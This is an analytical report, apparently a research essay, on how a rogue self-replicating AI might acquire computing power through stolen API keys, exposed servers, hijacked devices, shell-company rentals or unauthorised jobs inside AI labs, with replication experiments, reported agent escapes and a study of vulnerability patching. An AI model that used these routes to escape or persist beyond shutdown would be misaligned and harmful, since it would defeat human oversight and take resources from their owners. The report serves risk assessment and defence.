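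Anthropic expects the gap to close soon. It says a model with at most 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, says he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Copies may also learn from their predecessors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations when each generation could read notes left by earlier ones. In the growth formula, b would rise as the population aged.

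Slow installation is a weaker obstacle than it first appears, because newly installed agents could help infect more devices. Anthropic estimates that on the cheap TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up one new host. An ordinary computer worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent about 6,300 years. But if the number of infected devices doubled every day, which Digital Trends gives as Anthropic's rough estimate for the early stage, it would grow from one to two million in three weeks. That assumes that nobody cleans an infected device and that new targets never run short, so the spread would take longer than three weeks, but hardly thousands of years.

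The more serious obstacle is how little computing power the AI would gain. Its two million devices would provide about 40 H100-equivalents, which could be rented for under $60,000 a month at the price assumed earlier. A rogue AI running on household devices would meet the condition for growth but still have far too little computing power to matter, unless it used them to reach something better. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic researchers as saying that replication might take the form of a slow "digital slime mold", a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly, or a model that scams people for computing credits. The experiments come closest to the slime mould, but the other two would bring in far more computing power. According to The Korea Times, the study didn't demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial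 data centres.

Models have done less well on tests of getting money. Britain's AI Security Institute built RepliBench to test whether models can get resources, make copies of themselves and keep those copies running. Albeu reports that models managed some of the individual tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with keeping copies going for long periods. In the formula, identity checks reduce b and short-lived copies raise d.

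These results suggest that at least one published forecast was too early. In the scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the open release of a capable model, and grow to about 100,000 running copies by November. In October, Anthropic still described much weaker replicators as months away. Several AI agents did get out of their test environments during 2026, most famously those from OpenAI that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but Albeu says that engineers have so far contained the consequences by switching the models off. This worked because the agents depended on computing power that their developer controlled.

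### Falling behind the laboratories

Researchers on internet forums disagree about whether autonomous replication deserves much attention even once AIs can do it. Sceptics argue that a rogue AI would lose the competition for chips, because most advanced chips go to a few large buyers and sellers can refuse customers who won't identify themselves. The AI would also have to divert some of its effort to hiding from people trying to shut it down. And it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, with a tiny fraction of their hardware.

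A rogue AI that failed to keep up would lose income as well as its leading position. Lawful AI businesses have their own growth loop, in which a company sells its agents' work, rents more computing power with the profit and trains the agents to earn more. In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, the mathematical biologist alexwasburne points out that tools, from obsidian blades to phones, have always multiplied through people who found them useful. A useful AI could get chips through willing human partners, while a rogue one would have to steal them. As these rivals improved, a rogue AI that didn't would earn less per chip each month, until it could no longer replace what it lost.

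Sceptics also question whether escaped copies should be the main concern, because by the time a model can survive on its own, companies will be running millions of copies of similar models, some of them doing AI research. If those copies are misaligned, they will have better hardware and be trusted more than any escaped copy.

Cutting rogue AIs off from chips would be hard, because it would mean checking who rents every small cluster, including the eight-chip machines that universities and start-ups use. A shell company with a plausible website might pass the check. A rogue AI also wouldn't have to do all its own research, since it could switch to better models as others released or leaked them. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a leaked model replaces most of the existing rogue AIs in 2027, and the number of rogue AIs grows to about a million. This is an awkward way for a misaligned AI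 to keep up, since the better model might not share its goals, but the people whose servers are taken over may not care which model is running on them.

A rogue population can persist even if it falls behind. It only needs to replace its losses, and if it is spread over enough neglected machines, it has no central point that anyone can shut off. Anthropic researchers quoted by Cybernews want people to make it hard for such replicators to spread, but also to prepare for a world where they are "here to stay".

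Persistence could matter most if the laboratories slowed down. Suppose a rogue AI's resources double every eight months, as fast as everyone else's, so the ratio between them stays at 1 to 100,000. Governments then agree to halt the growth of computing power because AI has become too dangerous. If the rogue AI kept growing at its old rate, the ratio would double every eight months and reach 1 to 100 in under seven years. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has stopped because it has employees and a known address. The rogue AI would have neither, and governments might hesitate to order a pause that it could ignore.

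## Unsecured computing power

A rogue AI could seek computing power from five sources. It could use stolen credentials to run models that an AI company hosts, break into AI servers that their owners have left exposed, hijack household devices, rent chips under a false identity, or use spare capacity inside an AI company without permission. Its choice would affect how much computing power it got, how long it kept it, and what it could run.

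### Stolen credentials

Many businesses use advanced AI models remotely, by sending requests to a developer such as Google or Anthropic. Each request includes an *API key*, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Anyone who gets the key can use the models at the account holder's expense.

METR (2026) disclosed a theft of this kind in August. In March, attackers found a server that one of METR's researchers had set up outside the organisation's systems. The server held a key to publicly available models, and a fault had silently disabled its login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. The attackers used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of free credits from the models' developer.

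METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff run very large evaluations and were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had run into those limits. And the credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time there was no way to put a limit on such a key. The theft ended when staff realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, traced it to the server and cancelled the credentials.

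Most organisations would receive a bill if they lost almost $30,000 a day, but a small company might still find out too late. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who usually spent about $180 a month on AI services. In February 2026, somebody used their Google key to run up a bill of $82,314.44 in two days. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, but Google reportedly replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, which doesn't dispute the theft. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

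Converting these sums into chips requires a rental price. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that renting a gigawatt of AI computing power in 2026 costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. These figures imply a price of $1.24 to $1.62 per H100-hour, which is below the $2 assumed earlier, as expected for customers who rent by the gigawatt.

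At that price, $600,000 pays for 370,000 to 480,000 H100-hours, enough to run 740 to 960 H100s for the whole three weeks. The Mexican developers' bill would have paid for 1,060 to 1,380 H100s for two days. The thieves probably used less computing power than this, because the price of using a model also covers the developer's research and profit. Even so, one carelessly secured server may have given them several times the 200 H100-equivalents that the rogue AI started with in the earlier worked case.

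An API key gives a rogue AI access only to models that the developer hosts, with the developer's safeguards in place. An AI that had escaped with its own weights couldn't use the key to install itself, though it could get the hosted models to do work for it. If the rogue AI is itself a model that the developer sells, the key would in effect let it run more copies of itself, but the developer could switch them off as soon as it found out.

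Exposed keys are common. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live Google keys that gave access to Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Most of the owners had probably followed Google's instructions, since Google had told developers for more than a decade that keys for services such as Maps were safe to publish. When somebody enabled Gemini in the same project, the old keys could gain access to it without any warning. This created a small overhang, because harmless keys that had piled up for years became worth stealing. The owners of the exposed keys included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself, one of whose keys had been public since at least February 2023.

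Leon says a thief could run up thousands of dollars in charges per day on a single account. Charges of $1,000 a day on each of the 2,863 keys would have been enough to rent 74,000 to 96,000 H100s until the owners or Google cut off the keys.

### Exposed servers

The machine in METR's case was both an exposed AI server and the source of a stolen key, and the key was almost certainly worth more than the machine. A server with its own AI chips would be more useful to a rogue AI, which could install any model that fits, including itself. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory across those chips, enough for eight copies of a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, the small Alibaba model that replicated in Palisade's tests. GLM-5.2 would need two such servers with a fast connection between them.

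How long the AI could stay depends mainly on whether anybody is using the machine. The owner of a busy server will notice that jobs are running slowly and may wipe it. If the server is rented and idle, the theft may last until somebody reads the bill. Securing the server doesn't necessarily end the theft. METR's server was open to the public for only a few days, but the attackers had given themselves lasting access and kept spending for weeks.

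Idle AI servers are probably getting rarer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run language models is growing three- to fourfold per year, while demand grows about tenfold. Old chips have also kept much of their value. The Taiwanese news report *兩天就能賺10億美元 最新報告：AI營收已達支應成本轉捩點* (聯合新聞網) says that an H100 in its fourth year still rents for nearly 80% of its launch price, and that the rent rose over the past year. A shortage raises V in the formula for expected gain, because stolen chips are worth more. It also raises q, because owners have more reason to check what their chips are doing.

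### Household devices

Hijacked household devices are numerous but weak. By Anthropic's estimate for TV boxes, a million routers of similar power would provide about 20 H100-equivalents. Even that figure overstates their usefulness for running large models, which also need a lot of memory and fast data exchange, because the unit measures only the peak number of simple calculations that chips can perform per second.

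A model with eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A home internet connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would take an hour and three-quarters to send the model to another house, while a data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second would take a third of a second. In ordinary training, the machines have to exchange about that much data at every step, and there may be hundreds of thousands of steps. Running a model split across many devices requires less data, but every word has to pass through all the devices in turn, so each slow connection adds to the delay.

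Memory and connections matter even among chips made for AI. A Russian report on Epoch AI's research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents with about 262,000 tokens of context already in memory. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as its older H200 on this index, though its advantage in raw calculations is much smaller. The index is theoretical, and in a check with the model Kimi K3 the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output. But a rogue AI would have reason to run agents with long memories, so it would face the same limits.

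Developers who want to serve a large model cheaply use many connected chips. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, as quoted in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, gives 320 chips as the smallest unit the company used for the stage that generates text. Far fewer chips could have held the model, but each would have served customers less efficiently.

Gaming computers would be a better target than routers. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, mostly for video games. If a rogue AI hijacked a million gaming computers, each with a twentieth of an H100's speed, their combined speed would nominally equal that of 50,000 H100s. The AI could run a separate copy of a small model on each computer, but it could not use the computers together as a data centre.

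Two developments have made scattered machines more useful. One is *distributed training*, in which each machine or cluster trains alone for a while before sharing what it has learned. If they share every 500 steps instead of every step, traffic falls 500-fold, and the transfer that took an hour and three-quarters adds an average of only about 13 seconds per step. Each site still needs enough memory to train the model, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter. For the eight-billion-parameter model, that is 128 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 has, let alone a TV box. So distributed training would help a rogue AI that held several small clusters in different places, but would do little for one that held a million household devices.

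Small and openly available models have also improved, which probably matters more. The token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, fell from 72% in June 2025 to 33% a year later, according to 聯合新聞網. Azeem Azhar, whose research firm Exponential View published the figures, attributes this to heavy users choosing cheaper, faster models for relatively simple tasks. A rogue AI could do the same, but it would still need powerful hardware for the hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3, the best openly available model for cybersecurity in October 2026, six to seven months behind the best closed models, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, already took up more than a terabyte.

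The AI might keep control of household devices for a long time, because few people check what their router is doing. The theft may continue until the owner resets or replaces the device, or the maker fixes the flaw that let the AI in.

### Renting under a false identity

A rogue AI that rents chips through a shell company gets data-centre hardware, with plenty of memory and fast connections, and can run its own weights on it. It can keep renting as long as it pays its bills and nobody finds out who the customer is. Banks will probably put a stop to this before long if the AI pays with stolen cards, but if it pays with money it has earned, the cloud company may never have a reason to investigate.

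If an AI pays full price for computing power, the chips are barely a loose resource in the sense used here. The loose part is the weak identity check that lets the AI buy computing power. A false identity would therefore be most valuable to an AI that already had a good income from another source.

The trade in chips with China gives some idea of how much computing power can be used unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips and those rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both and estimates 2.8 million, but only to within an order of magnitude. It lists remote access and smuggling as the biggest sources of uncertainty. A rogue AI's use of 1,000 rented H100s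 would be far too small to show up in such estimates, though the rental companies would have records of the customer.

### Spare capacity inside AI companies

An AI company's own data centres, which are already built to run the most capable models, would be the best place for a misaligned AI to find computing power. Even one in a thousand of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would equal about 1,740 H100s, which is more than the METR thieves could have rented with $600,000 over three weeks.

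80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes METR's conclusion that AI models could start small unauthorised deployments at all four AI companies it studied, but would have trouble expanding them or keeping them hidden.

Some of the reasons why METR overlooked its own theft could apply more strongly inside a large developer. Staff there are used to enormous jobs, and a researcher who starts one may never see a bill. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went on research and training, where the work is experimental and an unfamiliar job may not look suspicious. But researchers at these companies compete for chips, so anyone whose experiment is queued has a reason to ask what is ahead of it. To end the theft, someone would have to trace the unauthorised job and shut it down, which is easier for a company that owns or directly rents the machines than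 for one trying to clean other people's routers.

### How the loose supply compares with the world's

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because new chips take time to install. More recent data from Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, show that the total computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Starting from about 12 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, that gives about 31 million a year later. This is a doubling every 8.7 months, close to the eight months assumed in the worked case.

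The table compares some of the supplies above with these 31 million, using the rental price of $1.24 to $1.62 for stolen credits. The figures for keys are upper estimates because they treat the whole price of model use as rent.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Two million hijacked TV boxes | 40 | 1 in 775,000 |
| METR's key, for three weeks | 740–960 | 1 in 32,000 to 42,000 |
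| The Mexican developers' key, for two days | 1,060–1,380 | 1 in 22,000 to 29,000 |
| 1% of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 17,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 2,863 Google keys at $1,000 a day each | 74,000–96,000 | 1 in 320 to 420 |

The largest figure is also the least realistic, because a thief would have to exploit thousands of accounts at once without Google noticing. No other row comes near one part in a thousand, the cap on loose resources in the worked case. Total computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of those chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Broadcom ships about as much computing power in an hour as the METR thieves could have rented with their stolen credits.

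If the contest depends on how many agents each side can run, a rogue AI has to grow even faster to keep up. Li estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, doubling every five and a half months, because newer chips are much better suited to running them. An AI that could steal only old chips would fall behind in agents even if its count of H100-equivalents kept pace.

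Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of total AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held about a quarter. These companies are among the best able to guard their hardware, but all except Meta rent out part of it, so a rogue AI might get in through a careless customer without defeating the company's own security. If the other owners still have 29%, they hold about 9 million H100-equivalents, far more than a rogue AI would need to get started.

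The five leading AI developers, including Google's and Meta's AI divisions, used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's explorer. Perfect accounting at all five would therefore still have missed most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, so its total also excludes gaming chips and other household hardware.

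### Closing the supplies

*Spending limits* would shrink the supply of stolen credentials most directly. If Google had cut off the Mexican developers at ten times their usual monthly bill, the thief would have reached the limit in about an hour at the average pace and taken $1,800 instead of $82,314. One of the developers argued for a similar system that stops or checks abnormal charges. But a small company whose product suddenly became popular would hit the same limit. METR has added spending alerts to its keys where possible. It has also tried to reduce spurious warnings, because an alert works only if somebody reads it and doesn't dismiss it as a false alarm.

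*Short-lived credentials* limit how long a stolen key is useful. METR has shortened the life of some of its own. A key that expired after a day would have cost METR about $29,000 at the average rate instead of $600,000, if the thieves couldn't get another. But the thieves still had access to the server, so they might have collected each day's new key from it. Short-lived credentials therefore work better against a thief who has only found a key than against one with access to the machine that uses it.

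Developers can also look for exposed keys and block them, which closes part of the supply without waiting for every customer to act. Truffle Security gave Google its full list, and by December 2025 Google had begun to stop exposed keys from reaching Gemini. But Google had at first called the behaviour intended, changing its mind only after seeing examples from its own websites, and it was still working on the underlying cause in February 2026, more than two months after the report. The problem remained in April, when ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reported that the security company Quokka had found more than 35,000 similar keys in about 250,000 Android apps, though not all of these are known to give access to Gemini.

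To protect exposed servers, METR now reviews the security of any application its researchers want to put online, and keeps public applications on separate systems from its internal ones. It also shut down old infrastructure it no longer needed, which protects against intruders of any skill level. METR doesn't report that any of its new measures has stopped a theft. Household devices depend mostly on their makers to fix flaws, which is part of the wider problem of unpatched systems.

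*Customer checks by cloud companies* are the main defence against false identities. Models had trouble with identity checks in RepliBench, which suggests that even ordinary checks help for now. They might not stop an AI with a human accomplice. People have got around stricter controls on chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk wants the American government to require checks on who rents chips, mainly to enforce its export controls. Such a rule could cover much of the supply, because more than 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A rogue AI would then look for a provider elsewhere, and a small one would be enough.

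AI companies could do the equivalent of a bank reconciliation by comparing the hours their chips ran with the hours staff had approved, and investigating any difference. They could do this without understanding what an unauthorised job was for or trusting an AI's account of it. But the records would have to be very accurate, because at OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, an unexplained difference of 1% could hide a deployment of 17,000 H100-equivalents.

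## Unpatched systems

Christiano hopes that aligned AI systems could make computers very hard to hack. This assumes that each flaw the systems fix leaves fewer for the next intruder, which security researchers have debated for more than twenty years.

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend, such as read private files or take over the machine. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could fix it. Once the software's makers learn about a flaw, they can write a *patch*, a change to the program that removes it, but the patch protects only the machines where someone installs it.

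### The supply as a stock

Let V be the number of flaws in the world's software, a the number of new ones that programmers add each year, and d the fraction of existing ones that somebody finds and fixes each year. Then

dV/dt = a − dV

where dV/dt on the left is the rate at which V changes. The stock stops changing at V = a/d. If programmers add 1,000 flaws a year and defenders remove a quarter of the stock, it settles at 4,000. If defenders then double their pace, it falls towards 2,000, but it takes about 17 months to get halfway there. And if AI tools meanwhile double the amount of new code without making it any safer, the stock stays at 4,000. Defenders can't use up the supply for good while people keep writing programs, though they can keep it lower than it would otherwise be.

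It matters to an intruder whether a flaw is unknown to everyone or known but still open, so this model counts the two as separate stocks. A known flaw stays open because nobody has written a patch or because the machine's owner hasn't installed it. Suppose software gains new flaws at a rate of a per year, researchers find a fraction f of the unknown flaws each year, and engineers and owners close a fraction r of the known ones. The unknown stock then settles at a/f and the known stock at a/r, so faster finding shrinks the unknown stock but doesn't change the known one in the long run.

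In the short run, an AI tool that finds flaws faster can make the stock of known, unpatched flaws much bigger. Suppose all 4,000 flaws above are unknown and the tool raises f from a quarter to one. Researchers start finding flaws at a rate of 4,000 a year instead of 1,000. If maintainers can fix at most 1,500 a year, a backlog builds up for about 21 months and peaks at about 1,600. By then there are fewer flaws in total than before, but many more of them are on somebody's list. An intruder who gets hold of the list can use those flaws far more easily than ones nobody has found, so free energy could rise while V falls.

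### Sparse or dense

In 2014 the security expert Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Dan Geer's *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014) points out that fixing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, while fixing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (circulated in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005), Rescorla examined how often people found flaws in a given program as it aged. Finds should become rarer if the supply of flaws is running down, but he couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. In that case, he argued, there is no reason to believe that publishing flaws reduces the total damage from break-ins, since publication also helps intruders.

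Whelan (2004), in *RE*, a reply on the mailing list where Rescorla had announced the paper, imagined a man who bails out a leaking ship, notices that the water isn't going down, and turns to trimming the sails. The analogy fits the world's software as a whole, where the equation predicts a constant number of vulnerabilities once a = dV. It fits Rescorla's question less well, because he was asking about individual programs after their release, when far fewer new vulnerabilities should be added.

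*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) gives better evidence of depletion. The study followed OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. It found that 61% of the code in the latest version dated from before the study and had not changed since, and that 62% of the reported flaws had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws became rarer over time, so the supply was running down, but their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years, which corresponds to a d of at most 27% a year. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used a smaller data set and predicted a faster decline.

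Later studies partly disagreed. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat, and found no sign that fixes were becoming rarer. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them, as one would expect if a shortage of labour, rather than of flaws, limited fixes. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. It found that both programs became more secure with age, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. In the model's terms, d accounted for the improvement in security, and a had not clearly improved.

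All these studies count reported flaws, so they miss any that people couldn't find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. It was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, when the supply of flaws seemed to be slowly running down. So flaws that are sparse for human searchers can be dense for a better one, just as a share price can be efficient relative to one trader but not another.

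### Would an intruder find the same flaws?

Patching a flaw hinders an intruder only if the intruder would otherwise have used it. A commenter on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) argued that patching may not help, even when flaws are sparse, if attackers and defenders search in different places, because defenders then remove flaws that attackers weren't going to use. By the same reasoning, patching helps even when flaws are dense if both search in exactly the same places.

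One way to measure the overlap is to count how often a second person finds a flaw that someone else has kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American policy institute RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. It found that a flaw lasted 6.9 years on average between its private discovery and its public disclosure, and that outsiders found only about 5.7% of the collection in a year. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits (the programs that take advantage of a flaw) lasted a decade or more, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. If a constant fraction of flaws disappeared each year, an average life of 6.9 years would imply that 23% lasted a decade or more and 20% less than 18 months, so this simple model fits fairly well. Severe flaws disappeared no faster than minor ones.

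Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes lower estimates than RAND's from Brown, of the zero-day seller Exodus, who put the average shelf life closer to one year and the maximum at three. He also said that the security industry had been growing exponentially, so RAND's average may have been too high for new flaws even then.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery in other data and found higher rates: 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, which suggests that researchers often search for the same thing at the same time. In the paper's first version, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a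 third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate depends on a guess about how many flaws the government held.

Even 22% is low for Christiano's purposes. If an aligned AI and an intruder both find flaws at random, the chance that the AI has already fixed any flaw the intruder would have found equals the share of all flaws it has fixed. If there are a hundred thousand flaws and the AI fixes a thousand, it removes on average only 1% of those the intruder would have found.

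AI may make it more common for different people to find the same flaw, because models trained in similar ways probably search in similar ways. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, has seen several researchers report the same AI-discovered flaw. OpenAI's tools independently found at least two flaws in dnsmasq, a small networking program, that are also on Anthropic's list. This overlap makes prompt fixes more useful and delays riskier, since somebody else may find a flaw while it waits to be fixed. In June 2026 VulnCheck asked how many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog adversaries would discover and exploit before Anthropic dealt with them.

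Fixing the vulnerabilities that a weaker model finds can still leave many for a stronger one to discover. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model released only two months earlier. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the earlier search evidently missed many vulnerabilities.

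Geer's speech proposed using money to increase the overlap. He wanted the American government to corner the world market in vulnerabilities by paying ten times any competing bid, and then to publish everything it bought. In this report's terms, the government would claim the flaws in order to close them. The aim, as Threatpost quotes it, was to "zero the inventory of cyberweapons". High prices would attract more searchers, and anyone who refused to sell would risk another searcher finding the same flaw and selling it first.

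Geer's plan works only if flaws are sparse enough to run out. If they are plentiful, the government pays high prices without much reducing the number left, and each published flaw exposes people who haven't installed the patch. The plan also depends on discovery being the expensive part, which was a reasonable assumption in 2014. An AI model can now do much of the searching for a few hundred dollars per flaw, so the government might do better to spend the money on repairs.

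### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the balance between attackers and defenders would change even if AI helped both equally. In their simple model of attacks through undiscovered flaws, more investment on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces this to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, so the defender has to find them all. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who keeps searching can eventually find nearly all of them.

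A toy version shows the effect. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability x, and the defender fixes whatever it finds before the attack. The attacker gets in if it has found at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has probability

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
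| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As both sides' tools improve, the defender's position gets worse until each side finds half of the flaws, then gets better. Near the bottom of the table, the attacker's skill hardly matters. If the defender has a 99% chance of fixing each flaw, an attacker who can find all ten still gets in only about 10% of the time. This partly answers the objection about more capable AI systems, but only if the 99% chance also applies to flaws that the defender's own tools are too weak to find.

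The toy model also favours the defender in other ways. Real programs change, so the number of flaws doesn't stay at ten, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is concerned with trailing-edge organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences. If such an organisation stays at 10% while its attackers move to 90%, a break-in is almost certain.

### What AI has done to finding and fixing

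In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. The systems found 54 of them and patched 43. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The systems also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

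The models soon became much better at finding security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, the shared components from which other programs are built. Mythos Preview followed in April. Through Project Glasswing, launched at the same time, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair important software. Anthropic said that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and that it wanted to use them for defence first. Project Glasswing is about as close as anybody has come to trying Christiano's proposal, although Anthropic was mostly worried about human attackers. The project also doesn't require Mythos Preview to be aligned, since a controlled AI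 could do the same work.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that the partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The update also cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

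Anthropic says that a thousand search runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw, which comes to a few hundred dollars per finding.

Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The count excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners find in their own software. These were the figures on 2 November 2026:

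| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, some without an outside check, so not every report went through every stage. Maintainers had patched only 12% of what they had received. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws reported to them, or 14%.

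Even the 12% is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 5,276 unique, valid flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Of these, 217 were fixed, or about 4%. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's own count of fixes had risen by 208, from the 421 that VulnCheck quoted in September. The reason for the gap isn't clear. Either share could rise soon, since Anthropic added most of the ledger's entries after September and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days.

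According to the May update, high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. If all 629 patches arrived in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers working at the same pace would need about four more years to clear the remaining reports, and the models would keep finding more flaws during that time.

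Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94% applies only to findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates.

Garrity found 1,654 duplicates in a ledger of 7,349 entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A searcher that keeps finding the same flaws may be running out of new ones it can find. But one flaw can crash a program in several places and so look like several flaws, in which case we can't infer much from the duplicates about how many remain.

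Vulnerabilities get fixed faster when a company owns the code. Businesses using Claude Security, which scans their code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, while open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers. Large software companies have also sped up their patching. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counts fixes for 418 vulnerabilities in a single monthly release.

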